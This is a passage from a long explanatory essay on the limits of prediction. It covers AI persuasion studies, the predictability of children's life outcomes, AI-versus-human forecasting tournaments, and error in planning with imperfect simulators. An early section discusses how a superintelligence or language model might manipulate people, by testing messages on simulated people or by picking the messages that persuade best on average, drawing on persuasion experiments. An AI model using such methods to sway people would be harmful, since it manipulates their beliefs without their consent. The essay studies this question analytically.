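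In practice, an observer can use evidence beyond the clerk's past behaviour. She can ask him about his reasons, find out how similar clerks behaved without supervision, or run a small test. A language model also contains a lot of information about how other people have behaved in many different situations. These sources can make one explanation much more likely than another, but they don't provide the guarantee Bellot and colleagues were looking for.

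### Influence without a detailed model

AI Impacts argued in 2023 that unpredictability makes people harder to manipulate. A superintelligence might simulate someone, test thousands of messages on the simulation, and send the one that worked best. This method would be impossible without an accurate simulation. AI Impacts thinks the best available models of people may be rough rules of thumb, which could put a fairly low limit on persuasion. It suggested comparing this idea with the most effective brainwashing people have achieved, but had not done so when it published the argument.

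The argument is convincing against some imagined plots. In one that AI Impacts describes, an AI says something that makes a listener use a slightly different tone with the next person he meets, which starts a long chain of events that ends in disaster for humanity. To carry out such a plan, the AI would have to predict each person's particular reaction, which is far beyond what today's twins can do.

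Most persuasion does not require predicting how each person will respond. A message that changes the minds of 3% of readers will change 30,000 minds if a million people read it, and the sender only needs to know which message works best on average. Twins seem better suited to this than to predicting individuals. When Park and colleagues ran five experiments on both people and twins, the effect sizes correlated at 0.92, though five experiments is a small sample. The twins typically exaggerated the effects about fivefold, but a persuader choosing between messages mainly needs to rank them correctly.

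A weak model of the individual also limits the benefit of personalising messages. Suppose two messages work equally well on average, but each works better on some people, and the difference in their effects follows a bell curve across people. The benefit of choosing a message for each person is then proportional to the correlation between the predicted and actual differences. With a correlation of 0.2, the persuader gets only a fifth of the benefit that perfect knowledge would bring.

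*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, tested whether personalisation makes language models more persuasive. Nearly 77,000 people discussed political issues with one of 19 models. Training the models to persuade made them up to 51% more persuasive, and instructions on how to argue made them up to 27% more persuasive. Personalising the arguments with information about the participant added less than one percentage point. The most persuasive models tended to make many factual claims, though more of these were false. This is strong evidence that a model can change people's opinions without knowing much about them.

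Personal information mattered more in a smaller experiment by Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025), in which 900 people debated either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic facts about its opponent, such as age and political affiliation, the odds that the opponent moved towards its position were about 81% higher than in debates between people. Without those facts, GPT-4 had no clear advantage over human debaters. Hackenburg's experiments had a much larger sample, so their estimate of the average benefit is more reliable, but personalisation may matter more in some kinds of conversation than in others.

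Even the models without personal information could adjust their arguments to each participant's replies. The experiments measured changes of opinion after short conversations, so they do not show how far a persuader could push someone with strong reasons to resist. They also did not test a persuader who talks to the same person for months and uses their replies to gradually learn the personal information that the twins lack.

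## How well a child's later life can be predicted

A child's school grades six years from now depend partly on events that have not happened yet, whereas a person's answer to a survey question two weeks from now depends mostly on what she already thinks. Sociologists have followed thousands of children from birth to learn what shapes their lives, and have used the same records to test how well anyone can predict what happens to a particular child.

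### The Fragile Families Challenge

The Fragile Families and Child Wellbeing Study follows children born in large American cities around the year 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. Researchers collected data at birth and at ages 1, 3, 5, 9 and 15. By age nine, they were interviewing the parents, the child and a teacher, and visiting the home to test the child and observe the neighbourhood.

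Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, describe a competition they ran in 2017, before outside researchers could see the data from age 15. They gave teams 12,942 variables about each of 4,242 families, covering birth to age nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's grades, the child's grit, the household's material hardship, eviction, whether the child's main carer had been laid off, and whether the carer had taken job training. The organisers gave teams the outcomes for half of the families to train their models, and scored the predictions on the other half.

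The organisers received valid entries from 160 teams, many of which used machine learning. The best R² was about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. With an R² of 0.2, the typical error is only about 11% smaller than it would be from predicting the average for every family. With an R² of 0.05, it is about 2.5% smaller.

The organisers also built a simple model with four variables. Three described the mother at the child's birth (her race or ethnicity, education and marital status), and the fourth was the outcome, or something close to it, measured at age nine. The best entries were only slightly more accurate than this model, and many entries were less accurate.

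The teams used very different methods but made similar predictions. For every outcome, even the two most different entries were closer to each other than the best entry was to the truth. The entries also failed on the same families, especially those where the child had unusually high or low grades or where there had been an eviction or a layoff. Combining the entries therefore helped very little.

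### Hundreds of other outcomes

Predictions were also poor for a much larger set of outcomes, which suggests that the six were not just an unlucky choice. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes*, tried to predict 484 outcomes at age 15 from the same study, such as how often the child eats breakfast and whether the child has taken honours courses. They trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31% of the outcomes the selected model did no better than predicting the average. The median improvement in R² over a regression that used only one variable was 0.01. These results come from half of the families, because the researchers are keeping the other half for a final check.

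A few outcomes were much easier to predict. R² was 0.53 for household income, 0.62 for the child's height and 0.63 for whether the child's parents were married to each other. Earlier measurements provide much of the information needed to predict these outcomes. A model that used only a child's sex and height percentile at age nine predicted height at 15 as well as the best of the thousands of more complicated models.

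### Two sources of error

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, divide prediction error into two parts. Imagine a group of children with identical answers to all the survey's questions. A model has to make the same prediction for each of them, so the best it can do is predict the group's true average. Its expected squared error is

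(spread of the children's outcomes around their average) + (gap between the prediction and that average)²

where the spread is the average squared distance. Lundberg and colleagues call the first term irreducible error and the second learning error. Suppose half of the children have a grade average of 2 and the other half 4, while the model predicts 2.5 for all of them. The true average is 3, so the irreducible error is 1, the learning error is 0.25 and the total is 1.25.

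To find out what the models had missed, the researchers interviewed 40 families from the study. They deliberately included many whose child had done much better or worse at school than the competition's most accurate model predicted. The main interviewer did not know the child's grades or the prediction.

Some of the important events happened after age nine. Bella had a happy childhood with two employed parents, but then her father died unexpectedly and her mother became depressed. By 15, Bella was getting into fights and struggling in class. Charles attended an online school and usually worked upstairs under his parents' supervision. In the one term for which the study recorded his grades, he worked in the basement and often played video games instead of studying. His grade average was 1.75, while the model had predicted 3.15. His mother then stopped him from working in the basement, and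 his grades recovered.

In other families, the cause was already there by age nine, but the survey did not record it. Lola's mother was involved in illegal activities, but an elderly neighbour got Lola ready for school every morning, and her grandparents provided an address that got her into a better school. She averaged 3.75, well above the predicted 3.04. Hennessey answered that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest of four options. In fact they fought physically, and her mother sometimes threw her out or called the police. Hennessey averaged 1.25 instead of the predicted 2.71.

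Lundberg and colleagues count all four cases as irreducible error, but the term means only that no model could do better with the survey's existing data. This error includes much more than uncertainty that no data could remove, because better survey questions could have reduced it. A question about neighbours, for example, might have improved the prediction for Lola. In *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, Yan and Rahal (2024) criticise the fixed division into reducible and irreducible error because better data and methods keep removing many kinds of error.

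Learning error is harder to illustrate with one family, because measuring it would require knowing the average outcome of many identical children. But one boy's story shows how it arises. His family's landlord took an interest in them and built a gym in the basement so that the boy could pursue his passion for fitness. Even if the survey had asked about such things, the model could not have learned how a home gym affects grades, because the study included perhaps one such landlord.

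Even a much shorter survey would have too many possible patterns to learn from the 2,121 children available to the teams. Lundberg and colleagues calculate that a model with 1,000 variables has 500,500 numbers to estimate if each variable can have its own effect and each pair can interact.

| Change | Irreducible error | Learning error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More children | Stays the same | Falls |
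| More questions about each child | Falls if the answers matter | May rise |
| A better learner, or more outside knowledge | Stays the same | Falls |
| Data from closer to the outcome | Usually falls | Depends on the number of children |

### What millions of records add

If learning error were the main problem, predictions should improve greatly with more people to learn from. Denmark and the Netherlands keep administrative registers that cover the income, jobs, education and family of their entire populations. Life2vec, a model built by Germans Savcisens and colleagues, turns the records of about 6 million Danes into sequences of events and processes them much as a language model processes words. *Processing a life like a language helps predict future personal events*, an article from SODAS, a social data science centre at the University of Copenhagen, reports that life2vec outperformed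 other advanced algorithms by 17% at predicting deaths.

That comparison does not show how much anyone should rely on a forecast of their own death. In Scientific American's *Can this AI Tool Predict Your Death?*, Christina Silcox, a digital health researcher at Duke University, said, "I would not quit my job and go to the Bahamas based on this." She blamed the difficulty of predicting lives in general rather than a fault in the model.

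The Dutch competition PreFer is a better test of scale because many teams worked on the same problem with both a survey and the registers. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. In the competition, 147 researchers used data up to the end of 2020 to try to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child in the next three years. They could learn from about 4 million people in the registers but only 987 people with known outcomes in the survey.

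Sivak and colleagues scored the models by F1, which combines precision (the share of predicted births that happened) with recall (the share of actual births that the model predicted):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The best register model had a precision of 55% and a recall of 64%, for an F1 of 0.59. The best survey model had an F1 of 0.76. Part of the difference arose because births were more common in the survey sample (22% against 15%), which makes a high F1 easier to get. After Sivak and colleagues adjusted for this, the survey model still scored 0.63 to 0.68. When both models made predictions for the same people, the register model's errors were larger.

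The best model scored three times as high on the register data as a model based on a few demographic facts, but this baseline is unusually weak. It scored 0.19, while predicting a child for everybody would score 0.26. The baseline predicted a birth only when the estimated probability was above 50%, which is rare when 15% of people have a child, whereas several teams chose their cut-off to maximise F1.

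Training on more people improved the predictions up to a point. The best register model scored 0.50 when the researchers trained it on a sample as small as the survey's, and 0.59 when they trained it on about 4,000 times as many people. Most of that gain came from the first 100,000 people. Adding more people of the same kind, described by the same records, would therefore improve this model very little.

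Language models did not change the result. *Language Models for Predicting Life Outcomes*, by Satish, Hafner and colleagues, describes training an existing language model on text summaries of 6 million Dutch lives, written from register data. In PreFer, a language model trained on lives written out as text and a version of life2vec both scored 0.57, slightly behind the winner, which used decision trees, a much older method. The Max Planck Institute for Demographic Research (2026) similarly reports that machine learning did not predict deaths in a long-running American survey significantly better than classical methods.

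Language models may help more where data are scarce. Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *LifeSentence*, trained a language model with 24 billion parameters on life histories from panel studies, most of which are too small to train such a model from scratch. They reason that the model has already learned a lot about how lives usually go, and that this knowledge can supplement the panel's own data. This could reduce learning error in a small survey, but it is less likely to help with the registers, where 4 million cases already provide most of what a model can learn from this kind of data.

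### Good odds for a population, weak forecasts for a person

The best register model is more useful for a large group than for one person. Out of 1,000 people like those in the registers, about 150 will have a child within three years. The model correctly predicts this for 96 of them (64%), but also wrongly predicts it for about 77 of the other 850 (9%).

| | Has a child | Does not | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
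| Model predicts a child | 96 | 77 | 173 |
| Model predicts no child | 54 | 773 | 827 |

People in the first group are over eight times as likely to have a child as those in the second (55% against 6.5%). A company that sells prams could save most of its advertising budget by writing only to the first group. But predicting that any one person in that group will have a child would still be wrong 45% of the time.

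Predictions of rarer events are even less reliable for individuals. If the same model were predicting something that happens to 2% of people, and it caught 64% of cases and wrongly flagged 9% of everyone else, it would flag about 13 people correctly and 88 wrongly out of every 1,000. About seven in eight warnings would be false. A charity might still use them to decide whom to offer advice, since an unnecessary offer does little harm, but a child-protection agency that removed children from their homes on the same evidence would usually be wrong.

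Totals are easier to predict than individual outcomes because individual surprises cancel out. If 100,000 people each have an independent 15% chance of having a child, the expected number of parents is 15,000, and the typical deviation is only about 113. A town can therefore plan its maternity wards without knowing who will need them. Its forecast will fail if something such as a recession changes everyone's chances at once.

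### Whether better data would solve the problem

Critics of these studies can argue, with good evidence from PreFer, that the low scores reflect poor data rather than unpredictable lives. A model that used only people's stated plans to have children scored 0.64 on the survey sample, and only 38% of the survey entries beat it. Two of the top models scored substantially lower when Sivak and colleagues removed this information. Asking people about their plans was more useful for prediction than decades of tax and employment records. The data also lacked medical and genetic information, which might have helped.

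To estimate how much better predictions could get, Sivak and colleagues simulated a population in which luck affected only conception, pregnancy and contraception. Every couple who wanted a child tried continuously, nobody changed their mind, and the model had data on everyone's age, their intentions and whether they had a partner. The best possible F1 was 0.86 to 0.94 for the survey and 0.88 to 0.96 for the registers, depending on how many births came from failed contraception.

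The actual scores of 0.76 and 0.59 are well below these ceilings, so biological luck explains only part of the error. Real couples also separate, lose jobs and change their minds, which probably makes the true ceiling lower. Medical tests could raise it, since some of the variation in fertility that the simulation treats as luck has measurable causes.

The critics are therefore right that better information would improve the predictions, but the interviews suggest it would be hard to collect. Lundberg and colleagues found no small set of extra questions that would have greatly improved the predictions of grades. A neighbour mattered in one family and a basement in another. A survey that covered every such detail would be enormous, and an ordinary model would have too few similar cases to learn from.

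A superintelligence would have an advantage here because it could judge from a description how much Lola's neighbour mattered, without seeing a thousand similar children. But it would need the description. It would also have trouble predicting Bella's grades, even if her father's medical records had shown some risk. Suppose the records implied a 5% chance that he would die before she turned 15, and suppose his death would lower her grade average by one point. The risk would lower the best forecast at age nine by only 0.05 of a point, so the forecast would still be far too high if he died.

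A forecaster who made a new prediction when Bella was 14 could take the death into account. Cantrell and colleagues note that models in American social services often predict only weeks or months ahead, compared with six years in the Fragile Families data. Those models may be more accurate for that reason alone, though nobody has yet measured how quickly such forecasts get worse as they extend further ahead.

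## How far ahead world events can be forecast

Elections, wars and oil prices depend on the choices of many people, some of whom have not yet decided. Psychologists have scored forecasts of such events since the 1980s. AI systems now compete with people in forecasting tournaments, and in September 2026 an AI system won a major tournament for the first time.

### From Tetlock's experts to the superforecasters

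In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock began asking experts to put probabilities on political and economic events. In 2005 he published the results, which covered tens of thousands of forecasts by 284 experts. On long-range political questions, the experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers. Tetlock and Dan Gardner later wrote in *Superforecasting* that the experts' accuracy had declined towards chance for events about five years ahead.

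The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded that long-term forecasting of history is "simply impossible", so they did not blame experts for failing at it (quoted in Sotala, 2016, *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*). If the three fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, they argued, the twentieth century would have been very different, in ways nobody can specify.

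Starting in 2011, Tetlock's Good Judgment Project asked volunteers to forecast nearer events, such as whether North Korea would launch a new multistage missile before 10 May 2014. The project scored forecasts on the Brier scale, where lower is better and always answering 50% scores 0.25. By the end of the first year, the best participants, whom Tetlock called superforecasters, averaged about 0.125 and the others about 0.185. Most superforecasters had no special knowledge of the subjects, yet Sotala reports that they outperformed intelligence analysts who could read classified files.

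The superforecasters were also more accurate 300 days ahead than the other participants were 100 days ahead. In 2015, Barbara Mellers and colleagues instead measured how well people distinguished events that would happen from events that would not. By that measure, superforecasters did as well at 300 days as regular forecasters did at 60, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Better use of public information therefore lengthened the forecasting horizon three to five times, so ordinary forecasters had been well short of any natural limit on questions of this kind.

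There is much less evidence about forecasts made several years ahead. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about the risks facing humanity. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups did about equally well on the 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025, so general forecasting skill gave no clear advantage over knowing the subject. In 2023 Tetlock and colleagues scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for up to 25 years ahead. Specialists predicted the spread of nuclear weapons better than generalists did, but did no better on changes in national borders. Both change slowly, which makes them easier to forecast.

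Long-range forecasters have few chances to learn from their mistakes, because a ten-year question takes ten years to answer. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, adds that forecasters may learn the wrong habits from short-range practice. For example, "Things will change more slowly than you think" is good advice for forecasting next month but may be wrong for the next decade. Old forecasts are also often too vague to score. Open Philanthropy gives the example of a 1964 prediction that a central data store "with wide access" would be running between 1971 and 1991. Its accuracy depends on whether "wide access" means thousands of people or billions.

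### AI forecasters against the best people

An AI forecaster is usually a large language model inside a program that makes it search for news, work out how often similar things have happened, and combine several answers into one probability. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several such systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its public test. Some of the test's questions are about how a data series, such as a share price, will move. Others come from betting and forecasting sites, and on these a system from Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast.

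The human side of the comparison is weak. The Institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with systems that answered different questions later. It acknowledges that this becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* makes the same point more sharply, though Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the result. Dominus (2026) notes in *The Copier Line* that ForecastBench gives entrants the current market price. None of the 527 entrants it had tested by August reliably beat that price, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. An entrant can therefore rank highly on market questions by staying near a price that other people worked out.

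Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a fairer contest, in which a team of ten professional human forecasters (the Pros) and a team of the ten best bots answer the same new questions. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probability for the actual outcome to the Pros' probability for it. A score of zero is a draw, and −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the scores so far.

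| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros | Statistically significant win for the Pros? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Summer 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Autumn 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Early 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Spring 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The latest score amounts to a difference of about 0.3% in probability. The best individual people were still ahead in the summer of 2026, when four of the ten Pros beat every individual bot, down from nine in the spring.

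The bots did better still in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to people and machines. An AI came third in the spring of 2026, and on 5 September AIs took first, second and fifth place in the summer cup. Its questions included the price of Brent crude and whether an outbreak of hantavirus would spread beyond a ship's passengers. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reported that Metaculus users had given a bot only a 15% chance of winning. A cup has only about fifty questions, so luck matters. Hindustan Times also notes that the people who enter are not necessarily the world's best forecasters.

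### Where the improvement came from

Better language models probably explain most of the improvement over time. The cup's winner, Jeffrey Liang, says he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on his bot, which beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them. He and the startups could use much the same models. Metaculus' *FutureEval Forecasting Bot Maker Survey* concludes from 39 developers' answers that differences between bots in the same season depend more on the program around the model. Metaculus has estimated that a good program improves forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the models themselves.

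Bots can also read far more than people. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the startup Preseen, says that a language model can do a week of his research in half an hour. For one question, Preseen's bot read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. But the choice of search tool seems to matter little. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* compares eleven bots that used the same model with different search tools, and any differences between their scores could have been due to chance.

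Pooling several forecasts improves accuracy up to a point. In spring 2026, the top bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pros, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Metaculus found that larger teams did worse because they included weaker bots.

Fast updating may explain why bots won the cup but only drew with the Pros. The cup rewards entrants for staying closest to the truth for longest, so a bot that revises its forecast minutes after an announcement gains points while people sleep. The contest with the Pros counts only the forecast in place when a question closes, which removes most of this advantage. Speed also helps in betting. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, but he told Astral Codex Ten that he could not repeat it because his AI had already taken the easy money.

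### Whether AI has lengthened the horizon

None of these results shows that AI can forecast further ahead than people can. The cup covers four months, and the spring contest with the Pros covered events up to May. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that most of the ForecastBench questions with known answers are the shortest-range ones. Nobody can check a good AI forecaster's five-year predictions yet, because there were no good AI forecasters five years ago.

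Long-range forecasts are easy to get. Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten asked two AI forecasters how likely it was that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. Their estimates were 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster's was 5 to 10%. The agreement suggests that the bots can imitate good forecasting practice, but all three estimates may be wrong for the same reason.

Researchers can test a model's forecasting without waiting for the future by giving it only old information and asking about events that have since happened. *AI Forecasting in 2026* explains that Metaculus distrusts such tests as proof that a bot equals a superforecaster because later information often leaks into them. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says the ideal test would use an AI from which researchers had removed all knowledge of modern events. Talkie, the model trained on text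 from before 1931, is an early and still weak version of such an AI.

Redwood Research's *Recursive forecasting* proposes a way to train models on long-range questions without waiting for every answer. In 2027 a model would predict its own 2028 forecast of some event in 2032. In 2028 it would predict its 2029 forecast, and so on, until the last forecast was scored against what happened. This makes sense because a forecaster who expects to say 20% next year, on average, should already say 20% now. The model would get feedback every year instead of only in 2032. But the early feedback comes from its own later forecasts, so a mistake it makes every year could go uncorrected until 2032.

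### The same songs in eight worlds

A forecaster who misses a hit song may have overlooked something about the song, or the hit may have been luck. We can't tell which from seeing events happen only once. In 2006 Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published an experiment in which the same songs competed for popularity in eight separate groups of listeners.

Music Lab was a website where 14,341 visitors could listen to 48 songs by little-known bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands. The site randomly assigned each of the others to one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every world began with the same songs and no downloads.

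Seeing other people's choices made the popular songs more popular, and different songs became popular in different worlds. Both effects grew when the researchers listed the songs in order of downloads. The songs that independent listeners liked best rarely did badly, and the ones they liked least rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest. "Lockdown", by the band 52metro, ranked 26th among independent listeners, but first in one world and 40th in another.

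The researchers ran eight worlds so they could measure how much the success of "Lockdown" varied when the song and the kind of listener stayed the same. If they had run only one, a critic could have explained the song's success as inevitable. Someone who knew exactly how much people liked each song could predict its average rank across the worlds, but would still often be wrong about its rank in any one of them.

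A standard mathematical model, Pólya's urn, shows how much waiting can improve a forecast. Suppose two equally good songs start with one download each, and each new listener picks a song with probability equal to its share of downloads so far. Before the first listener arrives, every final share from 0 to 100% is equally likely, and no amount of thinking can narrow the range. If the first song gets 70 of the next 100 downloads, its final share will be about 70%, with a typical error of 4.5 percentage points. The forecast improves because the early listeners' choices provide information that did not exist before they made them.

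The experiment used unfamiliar songs and a decision with nothing at stake, so its results may exaggerate the role of luck in elections or wars. In *Exploring Limits to Prediction in Complex Social Systems* (2016), Travis Martin, Jake Hofman and colleagues studied a real social system, Twitter. They tried to predict how widely a post would spread before it began to spread, using a very large amount of data about the posts, the people who wrote them and how well those people's earlier posts had done. Their best models explained less than half of the variance, and even explaining half would reduce the typical error by only 29% compared with always guessing the average.

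They then simulated posts spreading through an artificial network to see how well a perfectly informed forecaster could do. Better predictions were possible in principle, but only if all the posts were about equally appealing and the forecaster knew exactly how appealing they were. Slight uncertainty about their appeal made prediction much worse. For example, if each person who shares a post causes 0.9 further shares on average, the post will get about 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 shares in total, but if the figure is 0.95, it will get about 20. An error of about 5% in judging the post's appeal therefore doubles or halves the forecast.

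### Whether intelligence matters less at long range

The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that intelligence helps most with short-term goals, because detailed prediction is possible only over short periods. A cleverer agent can keep finding better short-term plans, but over long periods everyone has to rely on rules of thumb, and extra intelligence soon stops helping. They cite Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists have higher cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives, whose jobs involve longer-term goals. They conclude that a chief executive with AI advisers for short-term tasks might run a company as well as a superintelligence could.

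AI Impacts thinks the argument is partly right but needs changes. How chaotic a system is matters as well as how far ahead the agent looks. Finding good rules of thumb also takes a lot of skill, so the benefit of each extra bit of intelligence declines, but the skill needed to do as well as possible does not. If chief executives also need charm, companies may accept slightly less intelligence to get it, which would explain the Swedish figures without reference to time horizons. The figures also show only who gets each job, not whether more intelligent mayors perform better.

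*Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020) makes a similar argument from chaos and chess. Once a chess program was examining about half a million positions, doubling that number changed its move only about 5% of the time. The paper concludes that superintelligent machines would be only modestly better than people at planning. But it estimates that a player who finds a better move 5% of the time, and never a worse one, would win 60 to 70% of games.

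Sotala accepts that prediction has limits but replies that this does not show people are close to reaching them. He also cites Kahneman and Klein's observation that some activities, such as poker and war, are very uncertain but still reward skill. A good poker player cannot predict the next card but wins over an evening because she judges the odds better than her opponents.

The superforecasters' record favours Sotala for events up to a year away, because their extra skill lengthened their horizon at least threefold, which would not have happened if it helped only at very short range. Beyond a year or two, the evidence fits Barak and Edelman slightly better, since the superforecasters no longer outperformed experts, but that result rests on 38 questions and both groups may have been skilful. Music Lab supports Barak and Edelman where people copy each other, because the outcome then depends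 on choices that nobody has made when the forecast is due.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at forecasting geopolitical events, because they think people are already close to the limit. This prediction could settle part of the dispute, but so far the bots have only matched trained people, which fits their view and Sotala's equally well. The bots' improvement from −1.25 to −0.26 between spring and summer 2026 is too small to show whether they are still gaining on the Pros.

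Daniel Reeves also suspects that little room remains for better forecasts. A 2010 study he co-wrote found that prediction markets' typical errors for sports results and film takings were only 3 to 6% smaller than those of simple statistical models. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* argues in response that sports leagues deliberately keep teams evenly matched, and that the Pros on Metaculus beat a constant 50% forecast by about 0.13 Brier points, compared with 0.04 for the sports markets. It estimates a chance of about 70% that AI will forecast far better than the best people, though this estimate rests on loose analogies.

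A small improvement in score can also reflect a large improvement in skill. A gain of 0.13 leaves the Pros with a Brier score of about 0.12. If their probabilities typically miss the best possible ones by 10 percentage points, a forecaster who gave the best possible ones would score about 0.11, because a miss of 0.1 adds 0.1², or 0.01, to the score. Yet if the Pros offered even odds on an event with a true chance of 60%, a gambler who knew the true chance would make an average profit of 20% of the stake on each bet.

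## What faster search adds when the simulator is imperfect

A forecaster only has to estimate how likely an event is, but an agent with a goal also has to decide what to do. One general method is search, in which the agent tries out many plans in a simulator (a model that computes the result of each action) before carrying one out. A faster computer can try more plans, but the benefit depends on how accurate the simulator is. In board games the simulator is perfect, because a program can apply the rules exactly.

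### Searching with exact rules

A chess player typically has about 30 legal moves, and the opponent has about 30 replies to each. Looking two turns ahead therefore means examining 30² = 900 positions, and looking d turns ahead means examining 30ᵈ. A program that can examine N positions sees about this many turns ahead:

d = ln N / ln 30

A computer that is a thousand times faster can search about two turns further ahead (ln 1000 / ln 30), and one that is a million times faster can search about four turns further. Chess programs can also skip lines of play that a sensible opponent would never allow, which at best doubles these figures.

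A search rarely reaches the end of the game, so the program has to evaluate the positions where it stops. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, uses a neural network trained on games the program plays against itself. The network estimates who will win from each position and how promising each move is, and the search concentrates on the most promising moves. If that narrows the choice from 30 moves to 3, a thousandfold speed-up lets the program search 6.3 turns further ahead instead of 2.

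Even a small gain in depth can be decisive against a slower opponent. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes experiments in which a program's Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, rose with the logarithm of the computing power used to train it. This pattern held for Hex, and *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) reports it for Connect Four and Pentago. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) suggests that each Hex program may in effect have a pool of strategies proportional in size to its computing power, with the better strategy winning. If so, a program with twice its opponent's computing power would win two games out of three, and one with a thousand times as much would lose about one game in a thousand. The paper also reports that more search during a game could make up for less training, at a predictable rate.

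Anyone can predict that the chess program Stockfish 17 will beat a human player, but predicting its moves would require playing at least as well as it does. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, uses this example to argue that a superintelligence would also be hard to predict in detail but likely to reach its goals. The comparison is sound when the system has an accurate model of its surroundings. Stockfish has exact rules and a long record of victories, but a system acting in the world may have neither.

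### How small errors add up over a plan

Outside games, an agent usually has to learn its simulator from observations, so the simulator contains model error. A result called the simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh published in 2002, limits how much damage such errors can do. Suppose an agent can earn up to one point at each of H steps, and at every step the model assigns at most a share p of the probability to the wrong next states. A mistake at the first step can affect the points from all H − 1 later steps, a mistake at the second can affect H − 2, and so on. The model's estimate of a plan's total score can therefore be wrong by at most

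p × [(H − 1) + (H − 2) + ... + 1] = pH(H − 1)/2

With an error of 1% per step, the bound on the total error is 0.45 points out of 10 for a ten-step plan and 49.5 points out of 100 for a hundred-step plan. The bound grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so making a plan ten times longer makes the bound about a hundred times larger.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that the original lemma counts some errors more than once. After a simulated path has gone completely wrong, further mistakes cannot make it worse. Their tighter bound is H − [1 − (1 − p)ᴴ]/p.

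| Steps, with up to one point each | Original limit on the error | Corrected limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.45 points | 0.44 points |
| 100 | 49.5 | 36.6 |
| 1,000 | 4,995 | 900 |

The original limit for 1,000 steps is useless because the whole plan is worth only 1,000 points. No general formula can give a tighter limit than the corrected one, because some cases reach it exactly. For example, a robot might earn a point per step by staying where it is, while its model wrongly predicts a 1% chance at each step of falling permanently into a pit.

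These figures apply to the estimated score of a single plan. An agent that chooses the plan with the best estimate can lose up to twice as much, because the model's estimate may be too low for the best plan and too high for the chosen one. With a 1% error, the loss is at most 0.9 points over ten steps and 73 over a hundred.

Most real losses are smaller, because many mistakes do not ruin everything that follows. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) gives a bound for systems without randomness, in which each step multiplies the existing error by up to L and adds a new error of up to ε. After t steps the total is at most

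ε × (1 + L + L² + ... + Lᵗ⁻¹)

If L is 0.9, the total error never exceeds 10ε, but if L is 5, as on the pinball table, it can exceed two million times ε after ten steps. L also depends on the agent's own behaviour, since errors grow faster when the agent reacts strongly to small differences. A faster computer can compare more plans, but it does not reduce ε or p.

### Why a stronger search can choose a worse plan

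Suppose one plan in 10,000 gets a perfect predicted score because of a mistake in the simulator but fails in reality. A search that tries 100 random plans has only a 1% chance of including such a plan, and otherwise it probably chooses a decent one. A search that tries 100,000 plans will almost certainly include such a plan and choose it.

Ordinary random errors also make the model overrate the plan that looks best, and the problem grows as the search compares more plans. If the plans are equally good and the model's errors follow a bell curve, it overrates the best-looking of 100 plans by about 2.5 times its typical error, and the best-looking of a million by about 4.9 times. This effect, called the optimizer's curse, does no harm when the plans are equally good, but when they differ, an overrated plan can be chosen over a better one.

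A policy is a rule for choosing actions in every situation. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that a model must rank some worse policy above a better one unless it ranks all policies correctly or gives them all the same score. This holds even when the agent considers only nearly optimal policies, as long as it can vary the probabilities of its actions freely.

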